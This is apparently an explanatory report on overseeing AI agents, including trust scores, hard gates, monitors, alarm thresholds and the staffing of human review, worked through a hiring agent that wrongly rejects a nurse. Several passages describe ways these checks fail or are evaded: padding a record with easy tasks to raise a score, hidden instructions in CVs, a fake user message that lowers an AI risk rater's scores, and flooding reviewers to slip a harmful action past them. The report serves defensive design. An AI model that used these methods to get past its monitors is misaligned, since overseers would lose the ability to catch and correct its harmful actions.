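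The separate safety floor is meant to prevent this. AWS says that strong results elsewhere can never make up for a safety score below the floor, but it does not publish the floor's value. A floor of 75 would demote the agent in this example immediately, while a floor of 60 would leave it in T4. Adopters have to choose the value themselves, and in a case like this one it matters more than the five weights.

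It is also unclear how recruiters would reject proposals in T4, where people only audit actions afterwards. If recruiters no longer see proposals, the rejection rate no longer gives the software any information. AWS includes human overrides among the signals it collects after an action, but does not explain whether they lower the safety ceiling in the same way.

### Weighted scores and hard gates

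AWS's safety floor is a hard gate attached to a weighted score. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares gates and scores as separate approaches. Its score adds up signs of risk, so a higher number means more risk.

- Weighted score: allow the action if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … < τ. Each m is a risk signal between 0 and 1, each w is its weight, and τ (tau) is the threshold.
- Hard gates: allow the action only if g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 1 and so on for every gate that applies. A gate that returns "unknown" counts as failed.

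Suppose the provider checks each rejection for three warning signs: the extraction tool found no qualification in an application for a job that requires one (weight 0.45), the uncertainty range of the match score includes the cut-off (0.30), and the CV contains hidden instructions (0.25). The threshold is 0.6.

| Warning signs present | Weighted sum | Weighted score | Hard gates |
|---|---|---|---|
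| None | 0 | Send | Send |
| No qualification found | 0.45 | Send | Hold |
| Hidden instructions | 0.25 | Send | Hold |
| No qualification found and uncertain score | 0.75 | Hold | Hold |

The nurse's application belongs in the second row. Under the weighted score, her rejection is sent because the lack of other problems offsets the missing degree.

We took the weights and the threshold from an example in a software vendor's documentation that Zabolotnii analyses. There, a message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's credentials scores only 0.38, so it is neither quarantined nor sent for human review. He also found that another of the vendor's guides uses separate thresholds and gates, so practitioners know the difference but do not apply it consistently.

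To compare the rules, he built 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to write to a file. Half contained an injected fault, such as a disguised password or a file path leading out of the permitted folder, and the other half were harmless controls. Of the 87 faults, 63 called for a block and 24 for human review.

| Rule | Let through, of 63 to block | Let through, of 24 to review | Harmless cases refused, of 87 |
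|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the vendor's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Hard gates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with settings tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The zeros overstate the gates' performance because they come from a second run on the same cases. On the first run, the gates let through 7 of the 24 review cases. Zabolotnii discloses that he then improved the detectors before running the cases again.

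The tuned score does as well as the gates because its threshold, 0.05, is below its smallest weight, 0.25. Zabolotnii proves more generally that a score and a set of gates agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof assumes that weights and threshold are positive, that every signal is either 0 or 1, that both rules use the same detectors, and that each signal occurs alone in at least one case. Under this condition, any single warning sign reaches the threshold, just as it would fail a gate. If the threshold is higher than one of the weights, a case with only that warning sign passes the score but fails the gate. In the recruitment example, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.25 would hold every application with a warning sign.

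The same arithmetic is useful for AWS's design. An agent with a perfect score loses T4 if its score drops by more than 9 points. Every dimension is worth at least 15 points, so a complete failure in any of them would be enough. A partial failure might not be, since a fall in safety from 100 to 70 lowers the total score by only 6 points. The agent would lose T3 as well only if its score dropped by more than 29 points, which no single dimension can cause.

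Zabolotnii had written the first cases himself, so he asked an OpenAI coding model to write 124 more without seeing the detectors or any results. Of these, 79 contained faults. The gates and the tuned score let through the same 35. He attributes two of these to the test set-up and regards 17, such as obviously fake passwords, as outside what the detectors were meant to catch. That leaves 16 genuine misses among the 62 faults in scope, or about a quarter. Gates change how a system combines its detectors' results, but they cannot find a fault that no detector looks for.

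All of these cases are synthetic and come from a single field. They show how the rules behave on chosen inputs, but not how much harm either rule would prevent in use. Zabolotnii's full framework adds versioned evidence and human review to the gates. In another synthetic test, with 72 attempts to merge code, it did no better than a separately written system with the same capabilities, which made the same decisions. Refusing an action can also delay a service or fill a reviewer's queue.

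Some designs combine the two approaches. *AgentAudit* (2026) computes a weighted total from ten components but caps it at 30 if security, or either of two measures of reliable execution, fails critically. Microsoft (2026) published an open-source toolkit that scores agents from 0 to 1,000. In a post the following month, Microsoft described three ways to respond when an agent departs from its declared plan. The software can deny the action (a hard block), let it proceed but lower the trust score and send an alert (a soft block), or only log it. A soft block would be little use to the nurse because it would let her rejection go through.

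For recruitment, the most attractive variant is in *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), which sets a trust level for each skill instead of for the whole agent. Sensitive actions, explicitly including hiring decisions, stay gated however well the agent does elsewhere. The agent could then sort CVs unsupervised while a recruiter approved every rejection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly favours a portfolio of task-specific credentials over a single reputation score. This seems right, because scheduling a thousand interviews without a mistake is very little evidence that an agent can read a foreign diploma.

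### What an agent could do and what it has tried to do

With a single score, a dangerous job can also look like bad behaviour. KYA, the governance tool that Quadri describes, scores the job's danger and the behaviour separately, and high numbers are again bad.

The static score measures what an agent could do, given its tools, data and supervision:

static score = min(100, sum of factors × multiplier)

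The multiplier applies to dangerous combinations and cannot exceed 2. Counting only six of KYA's factors, the recruitment agent scores 79 before it has done anything: 5 points to start with, 8 for two tools that can change data, 6 for write access, 15 for handling personal data, 15 for being in live use and 30 for working without human supervision. KYA multiplies this by 1.3 because the agent can make changes in live use without supervision, then caps the result, 102.7, at 100, which is in the "critical" band. If a recruiter had to approve every decision, the 30 points and the multiplier would disappear, leaving 49, or "medium".

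The runtime score measures what it has tried to do that it should not have, normally over the last 24 hours:

runtime score = min(50, sum of weight × log₂(1 + count))

KYA counts six kinds of event, including attempts to use unapproved tools, attempts to reach another customer's data, and data leaks. It takes a logarithm of each count, so repeating the same offence adds less and less. Before weighting, one event scores 1, three score 2 and seven score 3. Quadri wants variety to matter more than repetition, and considers one unapproved tool call plus one leak more suspicious than ten unapproved tool calls. With equal weights, however, the formula scores the first case 2 and the second about 3.5. It matches his ranking only if a leak weighs more than about two and a half times as much as an unapproved tool call.

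Keeping the static and runtime scores separate helps a reviewer. Two employers may use the agent with identical settings and so have the same static score, but their runtime scores will differ if only one installation has tried to open another customer's files. Quadri then adds the two scores and caps the total at 100, which loses some of this information. An unsupervised recruitment agent with a static score of 100 would keep the same total however badly it behaved, so an oversight body should ask for both scores.

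KYA's gates also do not use the runtime score when deciding whether to allow an action. Quadri wants to avoid a feedback loop in which earlier misbehaviour blocks later legitimate actions. AWS instead lets recent behaviour change permissions directly. That limits damage sooner, but a false detection can restrict an agent that did nothing wrong.

### Arbitrary weights

AWS presents its weights as a starting template and gives no evidence for them. In the 30% case, doubling the weight of safety to 40% and shrinking the other four in proportion would lower the total from 94 to 88, and the agent would lose T4 even though its behaviour is the same.

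Quadri acknowledges that KYA's weights come from expert judgement, published guidance and adversarial testing, and that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. He argues that they are at least open to inspection. This is an advantage, and it also lets readers find mistakes. For example, his paper scores the same loan-review agent at 77 in two places, but with 30 points for working without supervision in one and 10 points for partial supervision in the other.

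*AgentCap* (2026), a system that controls agents' permissions, shows how much the settings can matter. It keeps a trust score t between 0 and 1, where high is good:

- after a normal action, t becomes t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
- after an anomaly, t becomes t × (1 − 0.3)

An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly, and the system isolates it after the third. The researchers then varied the starting score, the two rates and the two thresholds one at a time. Across 23 settings, the system isolated the agent after 1 to 10 anomalies.

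Settings can also change which behaviour looks worst. *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) turns hospital logs into a compliance score between 0 and 1. In its synthetic data, a doctor who looked at one record without authorisation every day for 25 days scored 0.420. A doctor who missed the legal deadline for erasing a patient's data scored 0.478, so the model treated the missed deadline as less serious. The researchers note that a hospital could reverse the order by giving more weight to the importance of the rule. The model distinguishes cases that a pass/fail audit would lump together, but deciding which is worse remains a value judgement.

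As a precaution, reviewers can recompute the score with several reasonable sets of weights. If the agent's tier changes with the weights, they should look at the components and ignore the total.

### Old scores after an update

A trust score reflects how a particular version of the software behaved. If the extraction tool changes from version 1.7 to version 1.8 overnight, the hospital's agent keeps its 94 points and T4 permissions, even though both are based on the old version's work.

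AWS partly deals with this before release. Any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack blocks the new version. These tests would not necessarily help if another company changed the language model behind the agent without telling the provider. AWS also does not say that a new version has to requalify for its tier.

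KYA computes a hash over 18 declared fields, including the prompt, the model and the list of tools, so it can detect an unannounced edit to any of them. Quadri states that the hash misses changes in how an outside model behaves or in what a tool returns. The diploma fault could easily be such a change, since the tool might keep its name and permissions but start to return fewer degrees.

The problem is worse when a tool and the agent using it belong to different companies. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) of Ericsson describe a mobile network in which one vendor's tool recommends antenna settings to another vendor's agent. A faulty model update makes the recommendations wrong. The tool's owner notices and restricts it internally, but the other vendor's agent continues to rely on it. The researchers propose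 a standard message to notify every user of a tool when its trust status changes, which they have so far tested only in simulation. In recruitment, the maker of the extraction tool might likewise stop using version 1.8 in its own products while the agent's provider continues to trust it.

Scores can also decay with time. In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent's score falls if it receives no positive signals. This makes sense for an idle agent, but it does little about a busy agent that has just been updated, because 250 routine actions a day may supply enough positive signals to keep its score up.

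A safer approach would tie each score to a version and move the agent down a tier after an update until the new version has its own record. In Zabolotnii's framework, human approvals similarly lapse if the input, the rules or the software changes before the action. A variant that kept old checks and approvals after a change got 5 of the 18 test sequences he wrote by hand wrong. However, an agent that is updated often might spend most of its time in the lower tier. Moving it down only for the skill that the update affects, such as reading CVs, would reduce this problem.

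### Gaming the score

Once permissions depend on a score, some people will want to raise it without improving the agent. In AWS's design, a bad action leaves the window after 50 more actions, so a run of easy tasks can push it out. *AgentCap* has the same weakness. After one anomaly, an agent needs 79 normal actions to get from 0.56 back to 0.8, which would take about a third of a day at the hospital.

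Wu and Konstantinidis try to prevent this by adding up penalties. Good behaviour does not reduce the total, which shrinks only as time passes:

- new penalty = old penalty × e^(−λ) + severity of new violations
- compliance score = 1 − tanh(new penalty)

The function tanh converts a penalty of any size into a number between 0 and 1. The constant λ (lambda) sets how fast the score recovers after a penalty. In the paper's analysis, a setting of 1.0 brought the score back to nearly perfect in about ten days, and a setting of 0.1 took much longer. A provider could benefit by choosing a high λ.

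The people who supply the data can also distort it. If recruiters approve proposals quickly to protect their own performance figures, the rejection rate falls and the agent's safety ceiling rises, so an AWS score could improve because human review has got worse.

Attackers may target the scoring software itself. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model rated each action's risk from 0 to 10, and a person had to approve anything rated 3 or higher. When the system's own developers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating was below 3. An applicant could try the same thing with hidden text in a CV. A model's judgement of text written by an outsider should therefore not be the only check on an agent's consequential actions.

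AWS counters this by mixing artificial cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic and checking whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. If somebody thought to include a fake application from a qualified nurse with a foreign diploma, it might expose the diploma fault, because the agent would send a rejection instead of correctly adding the applicant to the shortlist.

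### Faults that no detector looks for

Without such a test case, the nurse's rejection would hardly affect any of these scores, because the agent used permitted tools in the usual order and finished without a retry. AWS's accuracy measure would detect the mistake only if the hospital had a correct answer to compare with the agent's output, and KYA's runtime score would stay at zero.

Adding a detector may not be enough either. Suppose *AgentCap* flagged every misread diploma as an anomaly, and one occurred after every 999 normal actions. The score would fall from almost 1 to 0.7, then climb back above 0.95 within 179 normal actions, well before the next error. The agent would never lose a permission, and the fault could continue for years.

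Scores like these judge an agent by its recent actions, but some harms are visible only across many actions. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five $4,800 transfers to the same account that each look normal but together suggest fraud. Its proposed system estimates three kinds of hidden risk: changes in the agent's overall behaviour, suspicious sequences of actions, and differences in how it treats groups of people. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet evaluated the system empirically.

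For the recruitment agent, the comparison between groups is the most promising of these, because it could reveal the diploma fault even though no single trace looks wrong. The log would have to record where applicants trained and cover enough applicants to rule out chance. The result should go to a reviewer as a separate risk signal, because a few good efficiency scores could hide it in a weighted total.

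## Setting alarm thresholds and staffing human review

A risk signal helps only if a reviewer has time to investigate it. The workload depends largely on the alarm threshold, which is how suspicious an action has to look before the software raises an alert. A low threshold sends reviewers most of the harmful cases along with many harmless ones, and raising it reduces their workload but means more harmful cases go unreviewed.

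### A day's alerts

Suppose the recruitment agent takes 100,000 actions a day and 100 of them (0.1%) are harmful, all wrongful rejections like the nurse's. The provider has added a monitor, software that checks every action and flags suspicious ones. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Harmful actions flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Harmless actions flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
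- Total: 1,089 alerts a day
- Review time at five minutes per alert: 5,445 minutes, or about 91 hours

Only about one alert in twelve is real, mostly because harm is rare. There are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a small error rate on the harmless actions produces most of the alerts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which does similar arithmetic for software agents, warns that overall accuracy is misleading when harm is this rare. The recruitment monitor is right about 98.99% of actions, but a monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% and catch no harmful actions. It is more useful to report the share of harmful actions caught at a stated false-alarm rate.

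Queensland's traffic cameras produce similar proportions in practice. Software looks for drivers using a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, and people review the possible offences. Seniors Discount Club's *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns* attributes these 2024 figures to the Queensland Audit Office: 208.4 million assessments by the software, 2.7 million cases for human review and about 114,000 fines. That is about one fine for every 24 reviewed cases, although a case without a fine was not necessarily a false alarm.

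The provider could raise the threshold to save time. The catch rates in this table are invented, but the trade-off is typical:

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts a day | Review hours | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 97% | 5% | 5,092 | 424 | 3 |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 91 | 10 |
| Stricter | 70% | 0.2% | 270 | 22 | 30 |
| Strictest | 50% | 0.05% | 100 | 8 | 50 |

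Moving from the original threshold to the stricter one saves 68 reviewer hours a day but misses another 20 applicants, so finding each of them would have taken about 3.4 hours. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on somebody's chance at a job. Moving to the looser threshold would take about 48 hours for each additional applicant found, which is harder to defend if the reviewers could use that time for something else.

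### What a clean record proves

A short run without mistakes is weak evidence that an agent needs less review. An agent that errs on average once in 100 actions has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 actions without an error, and 50 actions is the window AWS uses for its trust scores.

To rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a reviewer needs 299 actions in a row without a mistake. For an error rate of 0.1%, the number is 2,995, or 12 days of work at the hospital. The number needed is approximately three divided by the error rate. Someone must also have checked those actions, since a lack of complaints could mean that no rejected applicant knew what had happened.

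### Testing for a rise in harmful actions

After an update to the extraction tool, the provider might want to know whether the share of harmful actions has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%. Running an ordinary significance test every morning until the result looks significant would be a mistake. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that such tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, and that each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried a rolling test of this sort on data streams in which nothing had changed. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while a test designed for continuous use kept false alarms at the intended level.

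A sequential test lets the provider look after every action. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, a running total starts at zero and changes as follows (ln is the natural logarithm):

- after a harmful action, add ln(0.002 / 0.001) = 0.6931
- after a harmless action, add ln(0.998 / 0.999) = −0.0010015

Each step measures how much better a rate of 0.2% explains the action than a rate of 0.1% does. Suppose the provider accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real doubling. It then stops the test and concludes that the rate has doubled if the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944, or that it has not if the total reaches −2.944. Five harmful actions among the first 500 would raise the alarm. With no harmful actions, the test would end after about 2,940 actions.

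The average length of the test, if the rate really has doubled, follows from three steps:

- average change per action: 0.002 × 0.6931 − 0.998 × 0.0010015 = 0.000387
- average total at the end: 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.650
- average number of actions: 2.650 / 0.000387 = roughly 6,900

If the rate is still 0.1%, the same method needs about 8,600 actions. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 15,700 in either case. If contracts let the provider pool data from all 400 employers, it can collect 6,900 actions in under two hours. Collecting that many from one employer takes about 27 days, during which the hospital would continue to reject nurses.

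This result depends on several assumptions:

- The total stops exactly at the boundary. In reality, a harmful action usually carries it a little past, so the true average is somewhat higher.
- The rate is either 0.1% or 0.2% for the whole test. At a rate in between, the test tends to take longer and may end either way.
- Actions are independent. This fails if a hospital uploads the CVs of thirty foreign-trained nurses in one morning, because the same fault may then affect many of them at once.
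- Every action has a correct label. At five minutes each, labelling 6,900 actions would take 575 hours, so reviewers would need far longer than the agent took to produce the data.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) relaxes the independence assumption. Its test compares the reference rate with a range of higher rates, and it controls false alarms as long as the chance of harm at each step, given everything before it, never exceeds the reference rate. The batch of thirty nurses could still break that condition.

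Labelling is the larger practical problem. One shortcut is to review only the monitor's alerts and count the harmful actions that reviewers confirm. If the update doubles the harm and the monitor catches 90% of it both before and after, the confirmed share of actions would rise from 0.09% to 0.18%. The test would then need about 7,600 actions on average, which would produce about 90 alerts and take seven and a half hours to review. But if the update also halves the monitor's catch rate to 45%, the confirmed share stays at 0.09% and the test is very unlikely to detect the increase in harm.

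A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for permanent use. On pooled data, a provider that restarted the test whenever it ended would complete eleven or twelve tests a day and have a false alarm about every two days. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about one false alarm every three months, but detecting a real doubling would then take about 16,500 actions, or four hours of pooled data.

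Even a well-run test for a rise treats the starting rate as normal. If the diploma fault was there from the beginning, its 100 daily errors are already part of the 0.1% starting rate, and only comparing groups or looking at individual cases would find it.

Institutions have little experience with these methods. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers systems whose mistakes are discovered late, notes that nobody had yet applied them to judging governance evidence. It also points out that a harmless change should not trigger a costly intervention. For example, a job fair abroad might change who applies to the hospital without making the agent any less accurate.

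### Reviewing by risk and in stages

Raising the threshold is a crude way to save reviewers' time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people the cases that are irreversible, novel or high-impact.

This would work well for the recruitment agent. Only 20,000 of its daily actions are rejections, and these include all the harmful actions in this example. If people review only flagged rejections, the 1% error rate produces 199 false alarms from 19,900 harmless rejections. Adding the 90 real alerts gives 289 alerts a day, which take 24 hours to review. The stricter threshold saves about as much time but misses 20 more applicants. As with logging, the provider should still add a small random sample of all other actions.

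A second monitor can also remove false alarms before a person sees them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured error rates for this design in Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. A fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on each potentially risky action and errs towards blocking. A slower classifier then reasons about only the flagged actions. The last two columns below apply Anthropic's rates to the recruitment agent, for illustration only.

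| | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | Recruitment alerts a day | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 8,585 | 715 |
| Both classifiers | 0.4% | 17% | 483 | 40 |

The slower classifier can only cancel alerts, so it cannot reduce the number of misses. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions but misses on only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

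Anthropic also hides the results of tool calls from both classifiers, so that instructions planted in a file cannot influence them. Copying this would protect the recruitment provider's monitor from hidden text in a CV, but the monitor could no longer compare the CV with what the extraction tool took from it.

Cybersecurity teams have dealt with overfull alert queues for years. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, sort 119 publications into four stages of work: filtering, triage, correlation and help from generative AI. Correlation, or linking related alerts, could save the recruitment reviewers a lot of time. After ten alerts that all involve a foreign diploma and version 1.8 of the extraction tool, they could open one investigation instead of treating each case as new.

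### How well people review AI decisions

All of these calculations assume that a reviewer who sees a harmful action recognises it. Experiments suggest that this is often false.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

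Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking their own files. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people do not approve everything blindly, since users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Still, if the recruitment reviewers were as inattentive as the testers, they would recognise only about 12 of the 90 real alerts a day.

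More alerts could make the outcome worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set capacity and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With 125 actions by a coding agent and a capacity of 25 cases, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 57%. Turan notes that this pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue and was not observed in people. Anthropic's session data fit the general idea but don't establish the exact curve.

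In hiring, reviewers may also adopt the system's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group up to 90% of the time. When participants took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, they selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job 13% more often.

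*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) found much weaker reliance on AI. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, although the researchers had told them which model might discriminate.

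The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of the automation bias that Wilson and colleagues' results suggest. The difference may come from the participants, the instructions or the way each study presented its advice. But in both experiments, biased advice changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic model discriminated against them. So a recruiter's signature on the nurse's rejection would be poor evidence that anyone had corrected the agent's mistake. Showing recruiters the CV before the score of 41 might help, though neither experiment tested this.

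### Seeded cases and limits on workload

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers do by seeding their queue with cases that have known answers. AWS uses artificial cases to test agents, and Reid and colleagues recommend using them to test human reviewers too. For example, the provider could take a real nursing application with a valid foreign diploma, change the identifying details, and add the agent's wrongful rejection to the queue.

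Twenty seeded cases a day would take 100 minutes to review. If the team caught 18 of the first 20, its true catch rate could be from about 70% to 97%. If it caught 90 of 100 over a week, the range would narrow to about 83% to 94%. Seeding the monitor's input also shows what the monitor misses. Random checks would rarely show this because only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged actions are harmful, so a random sample of 500 would have about a 5% chance of containing even one.

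Seeded cases need a clear right answer, and reviewers often disagree about difficult ones. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the simulated reviewers' agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test made up entirely of clear cases will therefore make the team look more accurate than it is. Reid and colleagues suggest also having people re-examine past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their conclusions with the decisions reviewers made under normal pressure. This would also give reviewers some feedback, which the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they lacked.

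The same tests can help set a limit on each reviewer's workload. Suppose the provider starts with 60 cases per person per day, which is five hours of reading. At that rate, the original 1,089 alerts would need 19 reviewers, and the 289 flagged rejections would need five. If reviewers catch most of the seeded cases in the morning but few in the late afternoon, 60 is too many. Reid and colleagues would also track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the system. They suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that reviewers keep their skills.

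Reviewers need knowledge of the field as well as stamina. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. They also cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security centres, where thousands of alerts can arrive in a day.

### When the queue is full

Suppose the provider hires three reviewers when it needs five. They can read 180 of the 289 daily alerts, so the backlog grows by 109 a day. After ten days, 1,090 alerts are waiting, which is about six days of work for all three reviewers.

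When reviewers fall behind, the worst response would be to automatically send out held rejections that nobody has read. The agent would then decide the overflow cases alone, even though the provider officially has a review step. Quietly raising the threshold is little better, because it would shorten the queue only by keeping more wrongly rejected applicants out of it. A provider that does raise the threshold should record the change and estimate how many more of these applicants the monitor will miss.

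Reid and colleagues would require the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers once the review load exceeds the reviewers' capacity. For example, the recruitment agent could stop sending flagged rejections but keep scheduling interviews. Anthropic has built a comparable limit into Claude Code, which stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no one to ask, it ends the session.

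Review also has to happen before the hospital fills the post, or it won't help the nurse. The reviewers should therefore read cases in order of the vacancies' closing dates, and a recruiter at the hospital should read any application still waiting as its closing date approaches. Each employer averages 50 rejections a day, and a recruiter could read all of them in a little over four hours, but the agent might then save the hospital too little work to justify buying it.

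An attacker can also fill the review queue on purpose. In Turan's simulation, an attacker surrounded one malicious action with harmless ones to tire out the reviewer. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it escalated only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. Pausing the agent when the queue is full would prevent this, but then anyone could stop recruitment by submitting enough odd CVs. A separate limit for each employer would at least keep a surge of odd CVs at one hospital from delaying applicants at the other 399.

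## Deciding who reviews the signals and who can change them

When the review queue fills up and the recruitment agent stops sending rejections, someone has to decide when it may start again. The provider wants it restarted soon because customers are complaining, and so do the hospital's recruiters, who now have to read every application themselves. The nurse would probably prefer the agent to stay off until the diploma fault is repaired, but nobody has asked her. All of them have some claim to a say, and different people can hold the authority to stop the agent and to restart it.

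### Six powers

Review authority covers several decisions, and different people could make each of them:

- Setting the formula and thresholds: which signals count, how much they weigh, and how suspicious a case must look before a person sees it.
- Seeing raw records: opening the nurse's trace and comparing it with her CV.
- Narrowing permissions: for example, stopping the agent from sending rejections without a recruiter's approval.
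- Restoring permissions: letting it send them again.
- Hearing appeals: deciding whether the nurse gets a second reading.
- Publishing findings: telling the other 399 employers, or the public, what went wrong.

Suppose the hospital's head of recruitment held all six. In a busy week she might raise the alarm threshold, see fewer alerts, take this as a sign of improvement and widen the agent's permissions. The nurse's complaint would then go to her as well, and she could act in good faith throughout and still never find the fault.

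*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a system for banks in which the head of the business line gives each agent an impact score from 1 to 10 for the worst harm it could do, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign the score. This makes it harder for a manager to classify a profitable agent as harmless, though the researchers have tested their system only in simulation.

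Splitting powers can weaken accountability. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite the argument that a party can be properly accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. A careless split can give knowledge to one party and control to another. For example, an evaluator might know about the diploma fault but be unable to stop the agent, while the hospital might be able to stop it but not know about the fault. Anyone who may see the records therefore also needs a duty to alert those who can act on them.

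### Who could hold them

No candidate does well on every test:

| Holder | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Legal power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's recruiters | Know the job and the applicants, but only at one employer | Minutes | Low, since they want posts filled | Can switch off their own copy | Low |
| Hospital's risk function | Knows the rules, less about nursing | Days | Medium, with a different manager but the same employer | Whatever the hospital's board grants | Medium |
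| Provider | Can see all 400 employers if contracts allow | Minutes | Low, since it sells the agent | Controls the software, within its contracts | Low per case |
| Outside evaluator | Strong on methods, otherwise depends on access | Weeks | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Only what a contract gives it | High |
| Joint panel with workers and applicants | Knows how decisions affect people | Weeks | No single interest controls it | Usually advisory | Medium |
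| Public regulator | Little until it asks | Months | High | Can issue orders | High, and taxpayers bear it |

Although the recruiters have little independence, there is a reasonable case for having them review the signals, because they can settle a question about a nurse's diploma with a two-minute telephone call to her. Reed and colleagues say that the organisation using a system understands best how it will use it, but may not know of failures further up the supply chain. The hospital's recruiters meet the diploma fault too rarely to see a pattern. They also have to do the extra work if they narrow the agent's permissions, so they are not the right people to decide when the evidence is good enough to restore those permissions.

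A separate risk function, such as a compliance team that reports to the board, removes part of this conflict and can act within days because it already works inside the organisation. But management may be able to overrule it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Such a group can force leaders to put an awkward decision in writing, but it can't make the decision for them. Small employers also have no risk function, and a dental practice that uses the recruitment agent to hire one receptionist a year is not going to set one up.

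The provider can find the pattern and repair it for everybody. Reid and colleagues find that as agents begin to work across organisations, the available controls move out of the deploying organisation's reach. The hospital is already partly in this position, since it can switch off its own copy but can't repair the extraction tool. The provider should therefore be involved, but it should not make the final decision on thresholds or restoration, because it earns money when the agent runs unattended and would bear the cost of any compensation or lost contracts if a fault were found.

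Outside evaluators can say things that employees would find hard to say. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automating AI research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. The review is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company that gives it access, but it doesn't show how often evaluators hold back.

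Evaluators also create risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator can also be bad at the job. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends competence tests, public registers of members, complaints procedures and published disciplinary decisions. Accountants and doctors already work under similar arrangements.

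A joint panel can bring in people who notice different problems. For example, a nurse who trained abroad might ask how the agent reads foreign diplomas before anyone thinks to measure it. Such panels can also have formal power. In Germany, employers need the consent of the employee-elected works council for their guidelines on selecting job applicants, and since 2021 the law has explicitly applied this requirement to guidelines drawn up by AI. But a works council represents current employees, whose interests may differ from those of applicants.

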